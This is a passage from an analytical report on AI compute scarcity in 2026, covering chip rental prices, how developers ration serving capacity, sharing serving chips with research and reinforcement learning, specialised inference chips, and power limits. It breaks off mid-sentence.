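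Developers then turned to their competitors for chips. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Google also rents from the company. Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator cited by Kowalski (2026) in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. At the $10 to $12 per GPU-hour that SpaceX's large customers reportedly pay, Google's monthly payment would rent about 105,000 to 126,000 GPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, an investor newsletter, credits the rent from Anthropic and Google with making SpaceX's June share sale possible.

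In June the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it couldn't supply as much capacity as Meta wanted. Constantin (2026) explains in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams. Meta told staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved work to its own model, Muse Spark. Curry (2026) reports in *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* that the cap delayed some of Meta's projects. Both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times.

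Chip rents kept rising in the autumn. Nvidia's B200 cost $8.92 an hour to rent in early December, up 40 per cent from $6.38 three months earlier, according to an index by Ornn, which tracks actual rental deals. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported the figures in *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

Token prices, by contrast, fell after an initial rise. An index of what buyers pay per million tokens more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then slipped. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, found that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September. Part of the fall came from price cuts, including an 80 per cent cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and part from customers moving to cheaper models.

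Epoch AI had predicted that a shortage would raise the price of the largest models' tokens and push everyday users towards smaller models. According to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, users did move to smaller models, but a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic helped push token prices down even while chip rents rose. Token prices are therefore a poor test of whether chips are scarce. A company competing for customers may sell tokens cheaply while paying more for the chips that produce them, and it also rents chips for research, which brings in no token revenue. Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter fits this account.

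### Where one use took from another

Google's choices are the best documented. The company uses its TPUs to train its own models and run them in its products, and it also rents them to other developers. Anthropic alone may use up to a million. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026) reports that by May Google's own researchers were queueing for the remaining capacity. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that researchers need many chips to test ideas "at a big enough scale".

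Speculative projects were most at risk of losing out on compute. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) describes Google as concentrating on coding models, which rivals had already shown could make money. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, told Bloomberg that competing with a paying customer for a "pie-in-the-sky project" was "a tough position to be in". ARPU, a business newsletter, quotes the remark and reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spends an hour each week reviewing how much compute each team and project uses.

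One such decision became public because it involved Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project, according to Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*. Shazeer left for OpenAI soon afterwards, in June, to work on methods of building models, as Chang (2026) reports in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*. The timing suggests that compute played a part in the departure but doesn't prove it. The compute went to another project inside Google, so the episode doesn't show that serving took chips from research.

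In an October interview, Pichai said that Google allocates compute to DeepMind's research and frontier-model development first, then plans for its other businesses. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues", since Google Cloud could have sold the capacity. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that Pichai didn't say how much revenue or compute was involved.

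Pichai's policy and the May reports of researchers waiting behind customers can both be true if Google protects work on its next flagship model but lets other research compete with sales. Researchers also can't use compute that Google has already promised to customers, even if they have priority for the rest. Pichai said today's supply reflects choices made in 2024, because Google plans two to three years ahead.

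Research probably gives up computing capacity more often than the public record shows. Customers complain in public when a company closes a product or tightens its usage limits, but usually only the company's own staff know when it cancels an experiment.

### How sellers ration

A seller short of compute can raise prices, cap use, offer a smaller model by default, shorten the model's reasoning, or delay and close products. All five reduce what serving needs, so they leave more for research unless demand fills the gap. They differ in which users lose out:

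| Instrument | Example | What gives way | What it protects within serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | GitHub Copilot charging by the token | Long jobs of little value | Work that customers will pay for |
| Usage limits | Anthropic's peak-hour limits | Heavy use by subscribers | Quick replies for other users |
| Smaller default model | ChatGPT's Auto mode | Quality on some requests | The number of people served |
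| Shorter reasoning | Claude Code's lowered default | Long reasoning | Real-time replies |
| Closed or delayed products | Sora | Everyone who used the product | The remaining products |

Flat-rate subscriptions make some form of rationing almost unavoidable. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that someone who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of an ordinary office program costs little more than a light one. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as much, the provider needs nearly 100 times the compute.

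Charging by the token raises prices most for long reasoning and agent jobs, though customers who value the results can still buy them. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used to charge by the request, so a short question could cost as much as a long agent session. On 1 June it began charging by the token, and some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold.

Heim thinks developers prefer usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product. Alderson expected prices to rise eventually because the other measures could absorb only limited growth. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices instead, presumably because each feared losing customers to the other.

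Limits at peak hours work by moving flexible jobs to quieter times. Suppose average use over a day is 60 per cent of peak use. Spreading the work perfectly evenly would let the same chips handle about 1.7 times as much. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would use up that extra capacity in less than three months. Users would then keep the chips busy around the clock, leaving no quiet hours in which research could borrow them.

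A smaller default model needs less compute for each token. ChatGPT's Auto mode sends easy questions to a quick model and harder ones to a model that reasons for longer, and Anthropic began offering its mid-sized Claude Sonnet by default. Heim compares using the best model for everything to asking Einstein how to open a bottle of wine. Users lose little from a smaller model when their questions are simple.

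A provider can keep the same model but shorten its reasoning, so that it writes fewer tokens. If a lower setting cuts the tokens per task by a third, the same chips can complete about 50% more tasks. Users with hard problems lose most, because they benefit most from longer reasoning. They may not realise why the answers have got worse, since the model's name and price stay the same.

Buyers are also rationing their use. Companies have begun to set defaults that steer employees away from frontier models, according to Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian. Frontier models' share of use on Ramp's platform fell from 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. The top 1 per cent of spenders, who account for about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August.

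### Signs of surplus

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, argued in July 2026 that the shortage was temporary, because more than a trillion dollars of data-centre investment was on its way and inference was becoming more efficient very quickly. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he traces the shortage to a single use, software development, where AI suddenly began to work well. The field is fairly small, so its demand could level off once most programmers have adopted agents.

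The same argument allows for a much worse shortage. If a consumer use with hundreds of millions of daily users caught on in the same way, Evans points out, existing infrastructure couldn't support it at any price. He doesn't claim to know which uses will come next or how many tokens they will need. His case for a temporary shortage is therefore stronger on supply, where investors have already committed money, than on demand.

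By late November some suppliers were competing for tenants. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, Parekh reports. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which together provide roughly a sixth of Colossus 1's 8-bit arithmetic capacity. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23 per cent below the market rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

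Brokers also told The Information that some developers had rented more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). According to a summary by Faisal (2026), *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, one well-known startup was reselling compute even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Such companies sign long contracts to secure chips, then pay for them even when they have no training run to use them for. Brokers earn money from resales and might exaggerate the trend, but one would expect a resale market if developers had hoarded chips during the shortage. Anthropic took over surplus capacity from Musk's AI unit at about the same time as it decided to return the H200s, so that decision doesn't mean it needed less compute overall.

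Some of the new supply came from a new US rule barring Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expected some of those chips to go to the American market instead, which eases the shortage for American developers by worsening it for Chinese ones. Production is also growing. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

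Rents were still high compared with the summer. Ornn's B200 index had fallen about 9 per cent from its early November peak but was well above its September level. At $8.92 an hour, a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months, CFi.CN reports, and in a glut, competition would lower rents so that recovery took much longer. However, these indexes draw mostly on specialist rental firms, so they are a poor guide to the large cloud companies that account for most demand.

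Rents on longer contracts have fallen faster. Some multi-year rents fell by 30 to 40 per cent within a few weeks, according to Faisal. If short-term rents stay high while long-term ones fall, buyers probably think chips are scarce now but will be easier to get later. Pichai has suggested otherwise, at least for Google. He said in October that a new customer would find capacity for 2027 "incredibly difficult" to get.

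The surplus may also be the wrong kind of capacity. Musk said in December that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links between chips and falling for smaller ones that don't need such links, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk has an interest in describing them as scarce. If he is right, companies that serve models that fit in one rack can now find chips more easily, while those that want to train across thousands of linked chips still can't get enough.

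## Can one set of chips switch between uses through the day?

A developer that can't get more chips can get more work from the ones it has, for instance by running research on its serving chips at night, when fewer users are awake.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was switching chips between uses through the day in early 2025, according to its own account of its inference system, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. It ran inference on all its nodes during the daytime peak and moved some to research and training at night. Each node had eight Nvidia H800 chips. In the 24 hours to noon Beijing time on 28 February 2025, inference used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. Switching therefore freed an average of about 51 nodes, or 410 chips, which is 18 per cent of the peak number.

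### The daily cycle

Some services have a much larger gap between peak and average. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots 24 hours of traffic from a Microsoft service. The busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. If a service needs chips in proportion to its traffic, on average 41 per cent of a fleet sized for that minute is surplus.

Switching once in the evening and once in the morning doesn't need to be fast. Loading a large model from disk and starting it takes four to five minutes, so doing it twice takes about 2 per cent of an eight-hour night.

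When a developer serves customers worldwide, its total demand falls less at night. Suppose demand in one region follows a smooth daily wave that peaks at 1.7 times its average. Add an equal region eight hours away, and the combined peak is only 1.35 times the average. A third equal region, another eight hours away, makes the total constant. The developer can serve all these customers with fewer chips if it can send requests to distant data centres, but it then has fewer chips free for research at night. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts traffic and moves copies of models between regions to match. On a week of production traffic, with more than 10 million requests, the system cut GPU-hours by 25 per cent. Overnight agents and discounted batch work also add demand in the quiet hours.

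### Why fast serving needs spare chips

Requests also arrive unevenly from one second to the next. A batch job can wait in a queue while the chips catch up, but a user waiting for a quick reply can't, so the operator has to keep some capacity free. Queueing theory has a rule of thumb for how much, called square-root staffing:

capacity = load + *c*√load.

Load is the average number of requests in progress, and *c* is a constant that the operator raises to make waits rarer. If 10 requests arrive per second and each takes 10 seconds, the load is 100. When requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of the load, which is 10 here. With *c* = 2, the operator provides room for 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 requests at once, and roughly 3 per cent of requests wait.

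Ten such services with separate chips need room for 1,200 requests. If they share one pool, the load is 1,000 and the capacity needed is 1,000 + 2√1,000, or about 1,063. The reserve falls from 20 per cent of the load to 6 per cent, because a burst in one service often coincides with a lull in another. At a load of 100,000, the reserve would be less than 1 per cent.

This rule, which implies that the largest developers need hardly any reserve, assumes that users act independently. But a product launch or a rival's outage sends many of them to the same service at once, and pooling doesn't average out such surges. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows bursts exceeding the reserved capacity even for a popular model on an Alibaba cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs. Large services therefore keep spare chips mainly for these shared surges and for breakdowns.

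### Sharing chips between models

The pooling calculation also assumes that any chip can take any request, but a chip can only run a model whose weights it has loaded. Alibaba's cloud offers customers hundreds of models. Xiang and colleagues found that 94 per cent of them received 1.35 per cent of the requests but occupied 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 GPUs.

Loading each model only when a request arrives helps less than one might expect. If requests for a model arrive at random at rate λ and each takes time *T*, the chance that none is in progress is e^(−λ*T*). Of *M* models, the average number in use is therefore

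*M*(1 − e^(−λ*T*)).

In Alibaba's case, a typical model received one request every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it. Nearly half the models were therefore in use at any moment, and a system that waits for a request to finish before switching can fit only two or three models on each GPU.

Aegaeon switches a GPU between models in the middle of a request. It stops one model after a few tokens, moves that model's KV cache to ordinary memory, loads another model and later resumes the first. Xiang and colleagues cut the time for a switch by up to 97 per cent, to less than a second, and served up to seven models per GPU in tests. In production, Aegaeon reduced the number of GPUs used to serve 47 models from 1,192 to 213.

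Much of that 82 per cent saving may have come from removing spare copies of models, since one copy of every model would fit on 104 GPUs at the sizes Alibaba used. The gain also shrinks as users demand faster replies. When Xiang and colleagues required the first token within 2 seconds and each later one within 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon no longer beat a simpler system that keeps two models permanently on each GPU. A developer that serves a few huge, busy models would gain much less from this kind of pooling.

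### Filling the gaps

Such a developer can still run batch work on its serving chips in the gaps between requests, provided it can quickly return the chips to serving users when demand surges.

Tencent switches 8,054 GPUs between live requests and batch jobs using a system described in *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When a live request arrives, the system freezes the batch job on that GPU within a millisecond. It resumes the job only after the GPU has had no live work for twice the longest pause between decode steps, so each live request interrupts the batch job at most once. The system also keeps some memory free for live requests and sets aside more if they start to run short.

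Over one week, the GPUs spent an average of 34.6 per cent of their time on batch work. That work would otherwise have needed 2,170 dedicated GPUs, equal to 27 per cent of the cluster, so an hour of batch work on a shared GPU produced roughly 78 per cent as much as an hour on a dedicated one. The wait for the first token rose by less than 5 per cent, and the time for each later token rose by less than 2 per cent.

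If a developer splits its pool evenly between research and serving and recovers the same 27 per cent from its serving chips, research gets 27 per cent more compute, or about 13 per cent of the whole pool. That gain is useful, but at the 2025 rate the world's stock of AI compute grows by the same proportion in only about six weeks.

Tencent's system keeps both models in GPU memory, which isn't possible if the batch model needs all of it. Ant Group, another Chinese company, instead switches the entire GPU from one model to another. The company's system holds the weights of a service with no recent requests in the server's ordinary memory while another model uses the chips (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ModelLess*). Resuming GLM-5.2, a 373-gigabyte model, took 3 to 4 seconds on eight Nvidia H20s, while starting it from scratch took more than 4 minutes.

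To find out how much time a company could lend this way, Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to 223 mostly little-used services on 1,100 H20s. If every service lent its chips after 60 idle seconds, 38 per cent of all GPU time would be available. Choosing the best waiting period for each service in hindsight gives these larger shares, before deducting the time the borrower needs to load and leave:

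| What the service promises its users | 5 s to wake | 60 s to wake | 240 s to wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under half of requests delayed, at most 0.5% take over 90 s | 48% | 43% | 8% |
| Average wait rises by less than 2 s | 47% | 18% | 9% |
| At most 1% of requests delayed | 15% | 11% | 8% |

A service that promises strict response times can lend little chip capacity to other work, even if its chips take only five seconds to wake up. Shi and colleagues describe the 38 per cent figure as an idealised upper bound because the calculation assumes unlimited batch work and ignores whether the free chips are in the same server.

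Under the 60-second rule, a service also reclaims each GPU about 99 times a day. The median gap lasts only 62 seconds, although most of the lendable time falls in gaps of more than an hour. It therefore matters how the system handles half-finished work. In a pair of four-hour tests on one server, the borrower produced 22 per cent more tokens when the system paused its requests and resumed them later than when it restarted them from the beginning. In both tests, about 12 per cent of the live requests waited more than 2 seconds for a first token, and the slowest 1 per cent waited 10 seconds or more. These delays might be acceptable for a small internal tool but would be too long for a voice service.

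### Reinforcement learning on borrowed chips

Reinforcement learning is better suited than other training to chips that are available only temporarily, because the model generates each attempt independently. If one chip becomes unavailable, the others can continue generating attempts.

Gao and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, generate these attempts on serving GPUs, which hold both the serving model and the model in training. Their system works on an attempt only when every waiting user would still get the next token on time. If users suddenly need more memory, the system halves the share set aside for attempts and moves the affected attempts elsewhere. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and serving still met its targets for the slowest 1 per cent of requests. Part of the gain came from having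 more chips, because the system could borrow up to 16 GPUs on top of 16 in one set-up and 64 on top of 48 in the other. The models were also small, with 8 and 32 billion weights.

A developer can also rent interruptible chips, which cloud companies offer at a discount but can take back at any time. *Spotlight* (2026) puts the discount at 71.5 per cent. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such chips to generate attempts and a reserved cluster to update the weights. In each round, the reserved chips first generate the beginnings of some answers, then pass the unfinished ones to the rented chips and start training on those already complete. Because the system collects every token as it appears, another chip can continue an interrupted answer after one prefill. Training throughput was 51 to 97 per cent higher than with the reserved chips alone, and the number of tokens trained per dollar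 rose by 28 to 49 per cent.

Saving each token also prevents a bias towards short answers. Suppose interruptions come at random, every ten minutes on average. A one-minute answer then has a 90 per cent chance of finishing without interruption, compared with 37 per cent for a ten-minute answer. If the system replaced each interrupted answer with a new attempt, short answers would be over-represented, and the model would learn to write less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives this as a reason for keeping a token-by-token log of every answer. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any task on its cluster at any time, so its training software has to handle frequent stops.

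### What is hard to move

Pretraining is poorly suited to chips that are available for only part of the day. Its chips work in step, so losing some of them stops the whole run until the developer restarts it from a saved copy with the work divided differently. Frequent changes could waste more time than the extra chips save. A developer that needs chips for serving will usually lose less by interrupting small experiments. The scheduler described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) automatically interrupts the jobs whose loss would displace the least work. It manages jobs on up to about 10,000 accelerators and finds places for new ones in under a minute. A new job must then load its weights and any saved progress before it can do useful work.

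The network is another obstacle. Spare chips tend to be scattered across many servers with slow links between them. *Spotlight* says this makes them suitable for generating attempts but not for tightly linked training. Even generation needs a fresh copy of the weights after each training update, and the serving chips may be in another data centre. Gao and colleagues found that sending the weights between clusters took up to 145 seconds. They cut this to under 20 seconds, even on a slow link, by sending only the weights that had changed, fewer than 5 per cent of the total at each update.

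Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model on a small set of new data, needs fewer chips and could run beside live serving. But its backward pass occupies the GPU for long stretches, and *DeltaServe* (2026) explains that a system must fit these between live requests without disrupting them. Demand can change in a fraction of a second, too fast for methods that reassign whole GPUs. Adding batch inference requests to a live service can also delay its users, according to *HyGen* (2025).

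A developer also has to control the chips it wants to switch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for these chips but may not be able to move them to research, even when few customers are using them at night.

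## Do specialised chips end the competition?

Specialised chips ease the competition but don't end it. Besides scheduling more work onto general-purpose chips, a developer can buy different chips for different uses, each more efficient at its own job. By late 2026 OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had all announced such chips, and early tests suggest that they produce more tokens per watt or deliver much faster replies. But most of them need the same factories and memory as other accelerators, and developers still have to decide how many of each kind to buy.

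### What a designer can change

A chip designer must divide a limited chip area and power budget between arithmetic units, memory and links to other chips. The ratio of peak arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is the number of operations a chip can do for each byte it reads. Pretraining and prefill apply each weight to many tokens, so they suit a chip with a high ratio. Decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth and suits a chip with a low ratio.

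The table below compares the GB200 rack from the earlier worked example with two inference designs. Jalapeño is the first chip OpenAI has designed for itself. Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips, called LPUs, that Nvidia builds with technology from the startup Groq. The Jalapeño figures describe a revised version of the chip and come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article. The LPX figures come from Nvidia and from daily.dev, a news site for programmers, which carries a summary of Nvidia's technical post.

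| Hardware | Peak operations per second | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 720 quadrillion | 576 | 1,250 |
| Jalapeño, one chip | 13.4 quadrillion | 15.4 | 870 |
| Groq 3 LPX rack | 315 quadrillion | 40,000 | 8 |

The figures may mix number formats, so only large differences are meaningful. LPX differs so much because its chips read from SRAM, memory built into the processor, instead of HBM. SRAM is very fast but takes a lot of chip area, so each LPU holds only 500 megabytes and the whole rack 128 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill almost all the SRAM in four racks, leaving hardly any space for KV caches.

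A chip for prefill can instead use slower memory. Nvidia's Rubin CPX uses GDDR7, which is cheaper than HBM. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) points out that this stops the prefill chips from wasting expensive bandwidth but still leaves arithmetic units idle in the GPUs that do the decoding.

A training chip needs fast arithmetic and fast links to thousands of other chips. Google has split its eighth generation of TPUs into TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips shares two petabytes of HBM, which works out to about 210 gigabytes per chip. TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes per chip, three times as much SRAM as its predecessor, and a network layout that more than halves the longest path a message has to take.

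### Separate machines for prefill and decode

An operator can also run the two stages of inference on different machines. One group of chips processes the prompt and builds the KV cache (prefill), then sends the cache over a network to a second group, which generates the reply (decode). Long prompts then don't interrupt other users' decoding, and the operator can choose hardware that suits each stage. Splitwise, an early system of this kind, ran prefill on H100s and decode on older A100s.

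Chips differ enough that assigning each to the stage it does best can increase output. *PDD* (2026) compares accelerators with a baseline chip on an agent-like workload of 64,000 input tokens, 90 per cent of them cached, and 512 output tokens. One vendor's chip reached 57 per cent of the baseline's speed in prefill and 39 per cent in decode. Another's reached 42 per cent in prefill and 56 per cent in decode. If each chip split its time evenly between the stages, the pair would average 49 per cent of the baseline in prefill and 48 per cent in decode. Giving each chip its better stage raises both figures to about 56 per cent, a gain of 15 to 19 per cent with no new hardware. The two chips ran different models, so the gain is only a rough guide.

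Running prefill and decode on different chips adds the time it takes to move the cache between them. For the 142,000-token coding session described earlier, Kimi K2.6's cache is about 5 gigabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to cross a 25-gigabit link and 0.4 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit one. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled prefill on an Nvidia A100 with decode on Groq's earlier hardware. The combination gave the quickest replies for most workloads, even over the slower link, but not when the reply was a single token, because there was no decoding time to save.

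Raising total output is harder than speeding up replies. In simulations, *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) found that chips specialised by stage gave up to 2.06 times the throughput of ordinary serving on agent workloads. Separating the stages beat ordinary serving only when the workload was prefill-heavy.

### What the makers have shown

These are the main products as they stood in late 2026:

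| Hardware | Designed for | Main published result | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Jalapeño | All inference | 1.5 to 1.9 times the tokens per watt of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 | First deployment due by the end of 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t | Large-scale training | Nearly 3 times the previous generation's compute per group of chips | "Coming soon" in November |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference and reinforcement learning | 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation | "Coming soon" in November |
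| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Fast decode | 3,400 tokens per second | Full production since August |
| Cerebras systems | Fast inference | Up to 750 tokens per second | Limited service |

Jalapeño has the most detailed results. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests on InferenceX with three open-weight models, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. Nvidia's systems took 1.7 to 3.6 times as long as Jalapeño to complete a response.

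OpenAI divides each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño leads on this measure, but multiplying by rated power shows that each GB300 produced about 20 per cent more tokens than a Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30 per cent more on Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño therefore looks better to a developer short of electricity than to one short of chips. However, a GB300 contains two large processor dies and Jalapeño only one, so Jalapeño still produced more tokens per die.

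OpenAI's most dramatic figure is 104 times the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1, at 169 tokens per second for each user. That was the GB300's top speed in the test, and reaching it took several GB300s per user. The ratio is so large mostly because the GB300 was at its limit, and it would be far smaller at the speeds of most commercial services.

Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They had seen no Jalapeño results on AgentX, whose long sessions put much more strain on the cache. They also consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison than the GB300, since it uses the same generation of HBM as Jalapeño and was already shipping in August. They found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, and about as many per dollar. Jalapeño has room to improve because, unlike Rubin, it ran without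 speculative decoding. Most of its production won't arrive until late 2027.

Nvidia (2026) reports that LPX set a speed record in a test by Artificial Analysis. The test used a 100,000-token context, but the model, Gemma 4 31B, was small enough for its weights to fit in the SRAM of one rack, since they take up 62 gigabytes even at 16-bit precision. For trillion-weight models, Nvidia advertises up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt when LPX works beside its Rubin GPUs, but this is a projection.

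In that arrangement, the GPUs handle prefill and the part of decode that reads the KV cache, while the LPUs compute the expert layers, according to daily.dev. Ian Buck of Nvidia says in CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* that the two racks work together on every layer for every token. Buying LPX for a large model therefore means buying GPUs as well.

Cerebras makes a chip about the size of a dinner plate and stores the model's weights in memory on the chip. OpenAI uses it to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, which would put the standard speed at about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI doesn't say what workload it tested, and it says capacity is limited. Cerebras (2026) plans to raise throughput up to fivefold by splitting inference between its own chips and AMD's, with production due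 in the last quarter of 2026.

Google's two TPUs have the least evidence behind them. Both results in the table are Google's own, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* does not name a model or workload for either.

### Choosing at the time of purchase

Developers who order chips that can do only one job fix how much of that job they can run when they place the order. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in stages, as Cerebras announced. The Wall Street Journal put the deal at $10 billion over three years, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026). By June it was worth more than $20 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026). OpenAI therefore committed to a large amount of fast inference capacity years before it could know how much it would need.

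Most specialised chips can do more than one job, however. Vahdat says that both of Google's new TPUs "can run various workloads", though less efficiently outside their speciality. Google recommends TPU 8i for reinforcement learning as well as serving. Jalapeño isn't designed for training, but it could generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. In the earlier example of a pool split evenly between training and serving, generating these attempts brought inference to 65 per cent of the work, so inference-only chips could make up well over half the pool.

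Research and serving therefore still compete for inference chips after a developer has bought them. OpenAI's own researchers, for instance, use its Cerebras-powered Ultrafast mode. OpenAI says some teams that used to start experiments overnight and read the results in the morning now expect to fit several rounds into a working day. Their work uses scarce capacity that customers might have paid for.

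General-purpose chips still provide most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's chips accounted for over 60 per cent of it in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, and nearly all of them can train models as well as serve them.

### The same factories

Jalapeño and Rubin use the same TSMC manufacturing process, and both need HBM and CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors and memory together. Each Jalapeño that OpenAI orders uses capacity that could have gone to a Rubin. Specialised chips may produce more tokens from that capacity, but they don't add to it.

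Memory has been under particular strain. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far have a combined HBM bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Total arithmetic capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so bandwidth per unit of arithmetic has risen by roughly a fifth to a third each year, as expected when inference takes a growing share of the work.

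This helps explain why HBM could hold back chip output in 2025. Designers were putting more of it on each chip, and a chip can't ship until all its memory is in place. The H200 has 76 per cent more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. If HBM production doubled while every chip moved from the H100's amount of memory to the H200's, the number of chips could grow by only 14 per cent.

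Cerebras avoids much of the competition for these inputs. Its systems don't use HBM, CoWoS packaging or 3-nanometre manufacturing, all of which it says are in short supply. They still need TSMC's wafers, data-centre space and electricity, but they come closer than the other products to adding to the world's total supply. The addition is small so far. Cerebras expects core revenue of less than $0.9 billion in 2026, while Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter.

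### Efficiency against flexibility

A simple model shows how much a wrong forecast can cost. Suppose that a share *f* of a developer's chips can only serve and the rest can only train, and that each does its own job *g* times as fast as a general-purpose chip. If serving turns out to be a share *p* of the work, the fleet's output, relative to the same number of general-purpose chips, is

*g* × min(*f*/*p*, (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)).

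With a perfect forecast, *f* equals *p* and the developer gets the full gain *g*. But a forecast could be far off. Serving's share of OpenAI's compute spending rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 51 per cent in 2025. With specialised chips 1.5 times as fast as general-purpose ones, a fleet designed for the 2024 split would have delivered only 76 per cent of a general-purpose fleet's output at the 2025 split. The specialised chips would have had to be about twice as fast to match the general-purpose fleet's output.

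Growth makes the problem much milder. OpenAI spent more on both research and serving in 2025 than in 2024, so it could have reached the new split by ordering mostly serving chips, without moving any old ones. This works when a developer foresees the shift at least a year ahead, but it would have helped little in early 2026, when demand for coding agents jumped within weeks.

Separate chips for prefill and decode face the same risk on a much shorter timescale. The balance of work between the two stages changes through the day with the length of prompts, the share of input already cached and the number of users. When prompts get longer, decode chips sit idle while requests queue for prefill. Operators can reassign identical GPUs from decode to prefill when this happens, but not chips that suit only one stage. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI chose one kind of chip for both stages for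 this reason, although they think separate pools can still be the better choice where demand is large and predictable.

Nvidia says its shared rack designs let an operator change the mix of GPUs and custom chips without rebuilding the power supply and cooling. But the operator still has to buy the replacement chips, at the prices and delivery times available then.

A safer course is to buy specialised chips only for work that is certain to exist. If serving will need at least 40 per cent of the pool and might need 60, a developer can cover the first 40 per cent with inference chips and the rest with GPUs. The inference chips then stay busy even if serving never needs more than 40 per cent. OpenAI seems to be hedging in a similar way. Richard Ho, its vice-president of hardware, told Axios that its supply would include Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD, and it still depends on Nvidia and others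 to train new models (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

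## When does electricity set the limit?

A developer may lack the power to run chips it already owns, or lack chips for a building that already has power. In 2026, electricity mostly determined where and when large new sites could open, while the supply of chips did more to limit total computing capacity.

### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts IT power into chips by starting with the power of a whole server per GPU, which is 1,944 watts for Nvidia's GB300. It multiplies this by about 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment on the site. Each GPU then needs about 2,216 watts, so one gigawatt of IT power runs

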